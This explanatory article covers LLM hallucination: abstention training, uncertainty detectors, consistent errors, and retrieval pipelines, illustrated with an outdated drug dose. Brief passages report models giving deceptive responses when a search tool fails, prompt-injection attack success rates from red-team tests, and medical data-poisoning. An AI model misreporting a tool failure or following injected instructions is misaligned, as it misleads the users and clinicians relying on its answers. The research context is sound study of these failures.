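Smaller open models hardly respond to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at *t* = 0.75. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The threshold still had little effect when the prompt stated the probability that the model's answer was right. A chatbot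 that abstains often may therefore not be taking the stakes into account.

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. The same study recalibrated P(True) and released an answer only when the result exceeded *t*. At *t* = 0.5, this let through 46% of answers, 71% of them correct, whereas the "I abstain" line let through only 7%. But the method depends on calibration questions that resemble the real ones. When the software was calibrated on trivia and applied at *t* = 0.75 to a dataset that included obscure people and places, it did worse than abstaining on everything.

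### Training a model to abstain

The most common training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each question, a grader gives each one a reward, and the algorithm makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable. *TruthRL* (2025) explains why the reward needs three levels. If wrong answers and abstentions both receive −1, a group containing only those two has no above-average answers, so the algorithm favors neither. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the abstentions in that group score above average and become more probable.

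These rewards also set an implicit confidence threshold for answering. If a correct answer receives 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*λ*, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct, *p*, exceeds *λ*/(1 + *λ*). TruthRL's penalty of 1 therefore trains the model to answer when *p* is above 50%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that each fixed penalty gives only one threshold, and trains a single model to follow different confidence targets. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can cut wrong answers substantially without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

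Three-level rewards can also lead a model to abstain on every question, as *KARL* (2026) found. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always earns an above-average reward. Once the model abstains on everything, all its answers receive the same reward, so the algorithm has nothing more to learn from. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how the model's several attempts at a question turn out. This method beat the fixed three-level reward on 17 of 31 datasets and kept the original accuracy.

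*Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with only 3 billion weights to handle unanswerable questions, and it rivalled or beat much larger models that lacked this training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained a model to put the exact words "I don't know" where its final answer would go, so software can reliably detect the abstention and could pass the question to a person.

Learned abstention can be fragile, though. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* trained a 7-billion-parameter model with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 in the prompts. At an untrained threshold of 0.3, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. At 0.75, it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to at least 93%. A version trained on four thresholds responded more sensibly to changes in the threshold, but the same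 instruction made it start answering again.

Commercial models have nevertheless become much better at answering from memory. The AA-Omniscience index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but an index of 46, which implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on at most 66%, so it was wrong on at most about 12%. These scores combine knowledge with abstention, so better abstention training accounts for an unknown part of the rise.

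### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely on problems with a definite solution, which might teach them to always give one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and others leave out necessary information. For example, a dog's owner states the prescribed dose of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

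To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where questions had been made unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. The models often invented the missing facts. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. Its reasoning sometimes included doubts that its final answer omitted.

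A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model. Small differences in these results may be unreliable, because a language model classified which replies were abstentions, and its labels matched human labels only 88% of the time.

Later tests mostly support the finding. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models on answerable and unanswerable questions, and they tended to do worse on the unanswerable ones. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, though this result came from four of the six pairs of models. According to the paper's title, rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention.

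Models from 2026 differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them multiple-choice questions on Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Some of this stability is reasonable, since removing the right answer gives a model no reason to change its reply if it could not recognize that answer. But a model that abstains often evidently does not necessarily detect when every option is wrong.

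### Steering and contrasting layers

Two older methods leave the weights alone and change the computation while the model writes. Both need access to the model's internals.

*Inference-time intervention*, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, steers a model along a "truthful" direction. The developer runs the model on questions paired with true and false answers and records the output of its attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Linear probes identify the heads whose outputs best separate true answers from false ones. For each of these heads, the developer computes a direction *v* from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones. As the model writes each new token, software changes the head's output **h** to

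**h** + *α* *σ* *v*,

where *σ* is the usual spread of outputs along that direction and *α* sets the strength. A weak push does little, and one that is too strong can damage the text.

*DoLa*, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", came from Chuang and colleagues the same year. Software can convert the hidden state of an early layer into token probabilities, just as it normally does with the last layer. Early layers often favour a word that merely sounds likely, while later layers add more specific knowledge. DoLa finds an early layer whose probabilities differ strongly from the final ones, then scores each plausible token by

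ln *p*(final layer) − ln *p*(early layer).

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is". The early layer gives Sydney a probability of 0.30 and Canberra 0.05, and the final layer gives Sydney 0.40 and Canberra 0.35. Greedy decoding would choose Sydney. DoLa gives Sydney a score of about 0.29 and Canberra about 1.95, so it chooses Canberra.

DoLa works here because the model had already learned something about Canberra. The steering results from *HACK*, described earlier, show the same dependence on what the model has learned. Neither method can bring out the 20 mg answer for taldorine, because the model never learned it. The old dose could score well as "truthful", since it matches everything the model learned.

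### Bringing out knowledge and adding it

Training for factuality usually brings out knowledge in a similar way. In preference training, a developer collects pairs of answers, marks the more accurate one and trains the model to make that answer more probable. Kalai and colleagues note that such methods have reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. The training text on those subjects usually contains the correction as well as the error.

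Abstention training also uses information already in the model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't. Training can correct this without adding to the model's knowledge. When the abstention-trained model in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* had to answer every question, its accuracy was only 1.5 points higher than before the training.

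Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, can add facts to a model. But Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues showing that fine-tuning on new information can lower the hallucination rate at first and then raise it. For taldorine, a developer would also have to know that the dose had changed and add the new leaflet to the training data. The model could then answer correctly without looking anything up, but only until the leaflet was next revised.

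## What happens when what the model learned is wrong?

If a doctor asks the model ten times for taldorine's maximum daily dose, all ten answers will probably be 40 mg, which gives a semantic entropy of 0, the lowest possible score. A hospital system that withholds high-entropy answers would release this one at any threshold, and the patient could receive twice the permitted dose.

Sebastian Farquhar, who helped develop semantic entropy, acknowledges in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* that "if an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He considers confident, systematic failures the most dangerous.

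### What an internal signal can measure

Every internal signal *s* depends on the model's weights *θ*, the prompt *x* and, if the method uses sampling, some random draws *ε*:

*s* = *f*(*θ*, *x*, *ε*).

The formula has no term for the state of the world. When the regulator lowered taldorine's maximum, 40 mg became the wrong answer, but the weights and the question stayed the same, so the signal did too, apart from random variation. Any threshold that accepted the answer before the change would also accept it afterwards. This holds for token probabilities, hidden-state probes and semantic entropy, and a better choice of *f* would not change it.

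Internal signals still predict accuracy across many questions, because most of what models learn is true. A model usually answers consistently when it learned the same fact from thousands of pages, and facts repeated that often are usually right. The signals fail when the repeated claim is false. A developer could train a probe to flag all drug doses as risky because doses sometimes change, but the probe would also flag the many doses that are still correct.

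### How detectors perform on consistent errors

Tan and colleagues measured how much worse detectors do on consistent errors. They built two test sets for each of four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion weights. All the wrong answers in one set were consistent errors, and all those in the other were inconsistent. The numbers of right and wrong answers were the same in both. These are the average AUROCs over the four models and two datasets, one of trivia and one of science questions:

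| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than guessing at telling consistent errors from right answers. Consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some right answers vary a little, so the right answers look riskier on average. The probe's performance fell less because it was trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Those labels carry some information about the world, or at least about the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

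Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, added such a probe to semantic entropy. They describe a "confidently wrong" regime, in which a model's false answers have low entropy. Their correctness probe uses the hidden state just before the model starts to answer to estimate the probability that the answer will be right. A small formula combines this estimate with the entropy into a single risk score. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of medical questions converted from multiple-choice form.

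On TriviaQA, the probe raised the AUROC most for Qwen3-4B, from 0.84 with entropy alone to 0.91 with both. Many of this model's answers, both right and wrong, had zero entropy, and the probe often gave the wrong ones a higher risk. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, the entropy-based methods could not get the error rate among released answers below 15% unless the system declined nearly every question, and adding the probe lowered this minimum.

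Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally helps. It clearly improves on token probability, raising the average AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.65 to 0.81. But the combined score beat semantic entropy alone in only 5 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, and its average AUROC was slightly lower than that of semantic entropy on both biomedical datasets.

They also tested whether a system could keep its error rate to a set target, using targets between 5% and 30%. For each target, they chose a threshold that met it on one group of questions, then measured the error rate on another group. On MedicalQA, the combined score missed the target by about 49 percentage points on average. Part of this gap arises because the metric uses the model's overall error rate when the system would have had to decline every question. The models answered only 17% to 23% of these questions correctly,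 so stronger models may do much better.

A correctness probe would probably miss the taldorine error too, because an answer key written before the leaflet changed would mark 40 mg as correct.

### Known but wrong, or never learned

A model that gives a confident wrong answer may be able to give the right one under a different prompt, or it may never have learned the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues separate these cases by asking each question six times with a direct prompt. They count a fact as known if all six answers are right and as unknown if none is, so Taldorine's new dose would count as unknown. The three models they tested, with 7 to 9 billion weights, got about 66% of TriviaQA questions right every time and about 30% wrong every time, with few in between.

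The researchers then repeated the known questions with different surrounding prompts, and the models got 4% to 14% of them wrong. Even prompts that weren't misleading could cause errors. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

Between 9% and 43% of these known-but-wrong answers had high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. The cutoff for "high" was set where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found a similar range, 10% to 40%, using one prompt in the voice of a child and another about two students taking a test. Confident errors were at least as common in a model with 27 billion weights as in its 9-billion version. Instruction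 training seemed to make the problem worse. About a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

Mitigations that rely on the model's certainty missed many of these errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested abstention based on token probability, the variety of sampled answers and the entropy of the model's predictions. All three methods missed a substantial share of confident errors, and the one based on sampled answers did worst. In *HACK*, prompts that told the model to reflect on its answer did even worse than the certainty-based methods. Hidden-state probes did better, and adding confident errors to their training data improved the results by another 1% to 5%.

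These percentages do not show how often models are confidently wrong because they learned something false. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* leaves such errors to future work. *HACK* has a category for them and suggests memorised falsehoods may be one cause, but it measures certainty only for facts the model could recall. Both papers used prompts chosen to provoke errors, so the rates in ordinary use may differ.

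Six wrong answers also do not prove that the model never learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it correctly. Two of these reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig.

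GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Reasoning let models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they had not stored.

Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that do not change over time. Their result is encouraging for such facts, because a developer may be able to correct many errors by letting the model reason for longer. But if a model has stored taldorine's old leaflet perfectly, more reasoning may help it recall the outdated figure of 40 mg.

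All these tests compare the model's answers with a known right answer. They can help a developer choose a remedy, but a doctor cannot use them to check a dose she does not already know.

### Where false knowledge comes from

If a myth appears on more pages than its correction, the myth can become the more probable answer. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions or biases from later training may cause consistent errors, but they did not test either explanation.

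Other false statements were true when they were written. In medicine, old recommendations remain in textbooks and journal articles long after the guidelines change, and Cochrane changed its conclusion on a third of the questions it reviewed more than once. If the change came before the model's training ended, the training text may contain both versions, and the model's answers may vary enough for semantic entropy to detect a problem. If the change came afterward, as with taldorine, the weights contain no information about the new version.

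Overruled law is particularly difficult because older legal texts stay unchanged when a court overrules a decision. Thirty years of opinions, briefs and textbooks still describe the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, so a model has to learn from later documents that the test has been discarded.

People can also plant false information in training data. Alber and colleagues simulated this by inserting medical misinformation into a popular training dataset. Even a small amount could produce a harmful model, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). If an attacker repeats the same false claim consistently, the model may show little uncertainty about it.

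In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose an uncertainty detector but accept that models can be certain of wrong or outdated knowledge. They say that correcting such knowledge typically takes targeted fine-tuning or knowledge editing, which changes what the model has stored about a particular fact.

### Does a second model give independent evidence?

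A second model might have learned the truth where the first did not. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors, and found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. They therefore ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined the two risk scores:

score = (1 − *λ*) × (first model's probe) + *λ* × (second model's probe).

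The weight *λ* was chosen on separate questions. For science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, that model's probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on consistent errors. The probe on Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.874 alone, and combining the two probes gave 0.879, with *λ* = 0.85. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best *λ* was 1, so the first model's probe added nothing. Much of the gain may therefore come from using a bigger model that has learned more. But size does not explain all of it, because second models with only 3 billion parameters also raised the AUROC, to between 0.836 and 0.845.

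How much agreement is worth depends on how often the second model repeats the first one's errors. Suppose that the first model is right 90% of the time, and that the second agrees with 90% of its right answers. If the second repeats 5% of the wrong ones, the chance that an answer on which they agree is wrong is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.6%.

If it repeats half of the wrong ones, the chance is 5.8%, not much better than the 10% for the first model alone.

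Several studies suggest that models make the same errors far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

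Some of this overlap could come from shared habits, such as favoring the first option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for such habits when it compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 still shared more wrong answers with each Claude model than chance would predict, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the three. The models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared.

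Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers and found that the judges' errors were about as correlated across companies as within the same company. Combining leading commercial models with open-weight ones gave the most independent information.

These results do not necessarily contradict the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found. In that study, the models wrote their own answers, and an error counted as shared only if the second model repeated it in every sample. The multiple-choice studies cover only questions that both models got wrong and offer just a few wrong options. The overlap for a doctor's or lawyer's questions could lie anywhere between these figures and probably depends on the cause of the error. Two models may well make different random errors, but if both learned from the same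 outdated leaflets, they will probably both answer 40 mg.

When many models choose the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found seven where at least 36 chose the same supposedly wrong option. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. But such cases were rare, and the key was usually right.

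For taldorine, when the second model was trained matters more than who made it. A model that learned from the new leaflet could answer 20 mg, which would give the doctor a reason to check, but she could not tell from the disagreement alone which dose is current.

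## How does retrieval ground an answer, and where can it go wrong?

The doctor can find the current dose of taldorine in the newest leaflet. A retrieval system tries to add that leaflet to the prompt before the model answers, so that the model can give the current dose of 20 mg even though it learned the old dose of 40 mg in training. This takes several steps, and each can fail.

### From document to prompt

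A developer first chooses the documents. If a hospital loads its own guidelines but leaves out a regulator's update that changes a dose, no later step can find the new dose. Software then splits the documents into passages, because most are too long to search or read whole. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), the paper that gave RAG its name, split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Splitting can separate a fact from its conditions. For example, a passage may include a 20 mg dose but not the heading that limits it to adults with healthy kidneys.

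Next, software builds an index. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word, and keyword search ranks a passage higher if it contains more of the question's words, especially the rare ones. This works well for exact names such as "taldorine" or a case number, but a search for "highest safe amount" may miss a leaflet that uses "maximum dose". Embedding search compares meanings. It converts every passage into an embedding in advance, then returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. It handles rewording better, but it can rank the leaflet for a related drug, or an old version of the right leaflet, about as high as the one the doctor needs. Many systems run both searches and merge the results.

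A *reranker*, a model that reads the question together with each of the best few dozen passages, can then improve their order. This is usually more accurate than comparing embeddings but far too slow for millions of passages. Finally, software copies the top passages into the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from them, and the language model writes its answer.

### The original formula

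The system that Lewis and colleagues built did not put all the passages into one prompt. It ran the model once with each passage and combined the results:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *R*(*z* | *x*) × [*G*(*y*₁ | *x*, *z*) × *G*(*y*₂ | *x*, *z*, *y*₁) × … × *G*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *z*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Here *x* is the question, *y* is an answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and *z* is a retrieved passage. The sum runs over the top *k* passages, with *k* set to five or ten during training. The sum is an approximation because it leaves out the other passages in the index.

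*R*(*z* | *x*) is the probability that the retriever assigns to passage *z* for question *x*. It is proportional to e^(**d**(*z*)·**q**(*x*)), where **d**(*z*) and **q**(*x*) are the embeddings of the passage and the question. The product **d**·**q** is large when the embeddings are similar. *G* is the probability that the generator, the model that writes the answer, assigns to the next token given the question, the passage and the answer so far. The part in brackets is the product of these token probabilities, which is the probability of the whole answer given one passage. The calculation is the same as in closed-book answering, except that *z* is added to the input.

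Suppose the retriever finds both of taldorine's leaflets and gives the new one a probability of 0.7 and the old one 0.3. The generator assigns a probability of 0.95 to the dose in whichever leaflet it is given and 0.05 to the other dose. The probability of "20 mg", the new dose, is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, and "40 mg" gets the remaining 0.32. But the leaflets may differ in little besides the dose, so their embeddings may be nearly identical. If the retriever gives each leaflet 0.5, each dose also has a probability of 0.5.

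A second version of the formula sums over the passages separately for each token, so one answer can draw on several passages. When this version wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on one passage to start the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another to start *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first word of each title, no passage mattered much more than the others. The generator could complete the titles from its own weights, so even an answer that started from documents drew partly on parametric knowledge.

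The system answered 44.5% of a set of real Google queries correctly, compared with 34.5% for a much larger closed-book model. Lewis and colleagues also showed that replacing the index updates what the system can answer without retraining. This is the main advantage for taldorine, because the hospital only has to replace the leaflet.

Most current systems put all the passages into one prompt and let the model weigh them. The model can then compare passages, for example to identify the newer of two leaflets, but the calculation no longer has an explicit *R* to show how much each passage contributed.

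### Repeated searches and other tools

A single search often misses information needed to answer the question. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. An agent asked about taldorine might find the old leaflet, check its date, search for a revision and open the regulator's notice.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checker that searches for evidence on each claim. A model writes a search query, receives five candidate sources and judges whether the evidence is enough. If not, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to five times. The fact-checker opens a few of the sources in full, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant 1,500 words or so before reaching a verdict. An older fact-checker, SAFE, always runs five searches and reads only the short snippets on the results page. When judging whether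 a source supported a claim, the *HalluHard* fact-checker agreed with human annotators 88% of the time and SAFE 82%. The comparison used only about 120 claims, so the difference is seven or eight claims.

Long runs can also introduce errors. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested agents that type commands on a computer, interrupting them with questions after different numbers of commands. The agents hallucinated more in longer runs when asked about uncertainty, but the length of the run made little difference for most other kinds of question. Some of the increase may come from the test itself, which cut the middle out of very long runs before asking the questions.

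Other tools return a value instead of prose. A calculator can multiply a dose per kilogram by the patient's weight, and a query to a drug database can return "20 mg" from a field called "maximum daily dose". The model has no paragraph to misread, but it can still query the wrong field or enter the wrong weight. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) tested agents that query databases, including one of hospital records, over many turns. Hallucination rates barely correlated with final accuracy, which the paper takes as a sign that models did not score well by ignoring the query results and recalling the data from training.

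### How losses multiply

Suppose that a search finds a relevant passage for 80% of questions, that the model uses such a passage 80% of the time, and that it reads the passage correctly in 90% of those cases. The share of answers that rest on a correctly read passage is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576,

or about 58%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why better search alone can disappoint. Even a perfect search would raise the share to just 72%.

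Some of the other 42% of answers are also right. If the model produces half of them correctly from memory, 79% of all answers are right, although only 58% come from the documents. For taldorine, the dose in the model's memory is wrong, so falling back on memory produces 40 mg. Unless the answer is labelled as coming from memory, the doctor will probably assume that the dose came from the leaflet.

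OpenAI tests a simple version of this problem by asking questions that need a web search while the search tool returns errors. In 2025, o3 gave a deceptive response 61% of the time, and GPT-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained to admit such failures, did so 11% of the time. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 9.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In a similar test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This is clear progress, but when a search returns plausible, useless passages, the model gets no error message or other obvious sign that something went wrong.

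### Missing, irrelevant and insufficient passages

When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the original RAG system still answered 11.8% of the Google queries correctly. A system that can only copy an answer from a passage would have scored zero. The ability to answer from memory also lets a model give a wrong answer when the search fails.

Irrelevant passages can lower accuracy even when the right one is present. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models with a correct passage alone, then with the same passage and four others that had similar embeddings. Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 94% to 84% overall, and from 83% to 72% on questions about drug doses. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may well be better at ignoring irrelevant passages. Megagon Labs also found that retrieval can make answers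 worse, depending on the type of question, the relevance of the passages and what the model learned in training.

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It is enough if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

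Because the definition requires only a plausible answer, a system can check whether the context is sufficient without already knowing the true answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged this correctly in 93% of 115 human-labelled examples. But the old leaflet is sufficient context for an answer of 40 mg, so the check would not protect the doctor from that answer.

Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is desirable because many of the passages contained the answer. However, the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages didn't contain enough information, and the researchers suspect that any supporting text makes a model more confident.

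When the retrieved context was insufficient, 35% to 62% of answers were still right, depending on the model and dataset, so refusing to answer in every such case would be too strict. Some of the right answers came from the model's memory, and some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the passage supplied one of several facts needed for the answer, and the model filled in the rest from memory.

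### When the document and the memory disagree

*ClashEval* measured how models respond when their memory conflicts with a source passage, whether the error is in the memory or the passage. The researchers had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses, from news reports, Wikipedia and UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians. Each model answered first from memory, then with the source passage, then with altered versions of the passage. For doses, the researchers multiplied the correct figure by factors from 0.1 to 10.

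| Model | Followed a wrong passage although its memory was right | Kept a wrong memory although the passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |

These models were much more likely to accept a false passage than to reject a true one. The experiment included many false passages, so the rates do not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

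Both errors can happen with taldorine. In the first, the search finds the new leaflet with its maximum of 20 mg, but the model answers 40 mg from memory. *ClashEval* suggests that this is uncommon, but more likely when the model is confident. The models were 1 to 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the passage, depending on the subject, when the probability of the remembered answer was 10 points higher. That probability may be close to 1 for taldorine's old dose, because it is the only one in the training text.

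The second error can occur if the developer retrains the model after the change, so that it learns 20 mg, but the hospital's index still contains the old leaflet. The model would answer correctly without retrieval, but it reads 40 mg in the leaflet and gives that dose instead.

The prompt's wording affects which error is more likely. Models followed the passage more often when told to keep strictly to it, and less often when invited to use their own judgement. The better wording therefore depends on whether the documents or the model's memory is more reliable for a given question, but a developer has to choose the wording before seeing the question.

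Wu, Wu and Zou also tried an automatic remedy. Software compared the probabilities of the model's answers with and without the passage, adjusted for the generally higher probabilities that passages produce, and kept the answer that then scored higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, but cases in which it wrongly kept its remembered answer became four times as common. The remedy could make matters worse for taldorine, because if the model gave its remembered dose of 40 mg a very high probability, the software might choose it over the dose in the new leaflet.

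### Outdated and false documents

A model is generally more likely to follow a false passage when the passage is close to the truth. For example, UpToDate gives 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the passage and 30 mg with it. When the passage was altered to give 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when the altered dose was 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20 mg.

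Outdated documents are usually persuasive. The old taldorine leaflet, for example, is genuine, comes from the manufacturer and differs from the new one by a factor of two. Models would probably accept it at least as readily as the altered passages in *ClashEval*, although that experiment did not test outdated documents. The most direct protection is to remove superseded documents from the index, or to label each passage with its date and status so that the search can exclude old versions. Both methods take continuing work, and a hospital can't apply them to the open web.

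The model's own earlier answers can also become bad sources, because they stay in the prompt as a conversation continues. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later answers.

People can also write web pages to mislead a model. In a *prompt injection*, a page contains instructions that the model may follow as if they came from the user. OpenAI reports a test with 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, in which an attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario. The estimated success rate was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. These attacks aimed at harmful actions such as data theft, so the rates don't measure how often a planted page leads to a false answer.

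### The same model with and without search

A test of what search adds has to compare the same model on the same questions, with and without search. Search greatly improves accuracy on short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA correctly without the web, according to OpenAI, and 95.1% with web search, according to Fan and colleagues. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so there is little room left to improve.

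OpenAI has also tested long answers. The questions asked about concepts, about specific objects such as places, and for biographies of notable people. A second model, o3 with a browser, then checked each claim. These are the percentages of claims that were false, from OpenAI's results with browsing disabled and with browsing enabled:

| Questions | o3, no search | o3, search | GPT-5-thinking, no search | GPT-5-thinking, search |
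|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Specific objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search helped most with biographies, which are full of dates and other details that a model may have seen only once or twice in training. But the choice of model mattered even more than search, as GPT-5-thinking without search made fewer errors than o3 with it on all three sets. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern when it gave five Qwen3 models search results to help them detect and correct hallucinations. The weaker models gained more from the results, but even with them could still do worse than the best models did without search.

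Tools add less to questions that need expert reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to Data Science Dojo.

Developers' 2026 factuality results often compare a new model with an older one, so they don't measure how much search contributes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, including on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gave more right and more wrong answers.

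*HalluHard* is a harder test of search because its questions cover details that rarely appear online and every factual claim needs a citation. It has 950 starting questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-ups. In the first three subjects, a claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source is wrong or does not support it. In programming, a response counts as a hallucination if it uses a software package or function that does not exist.

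| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
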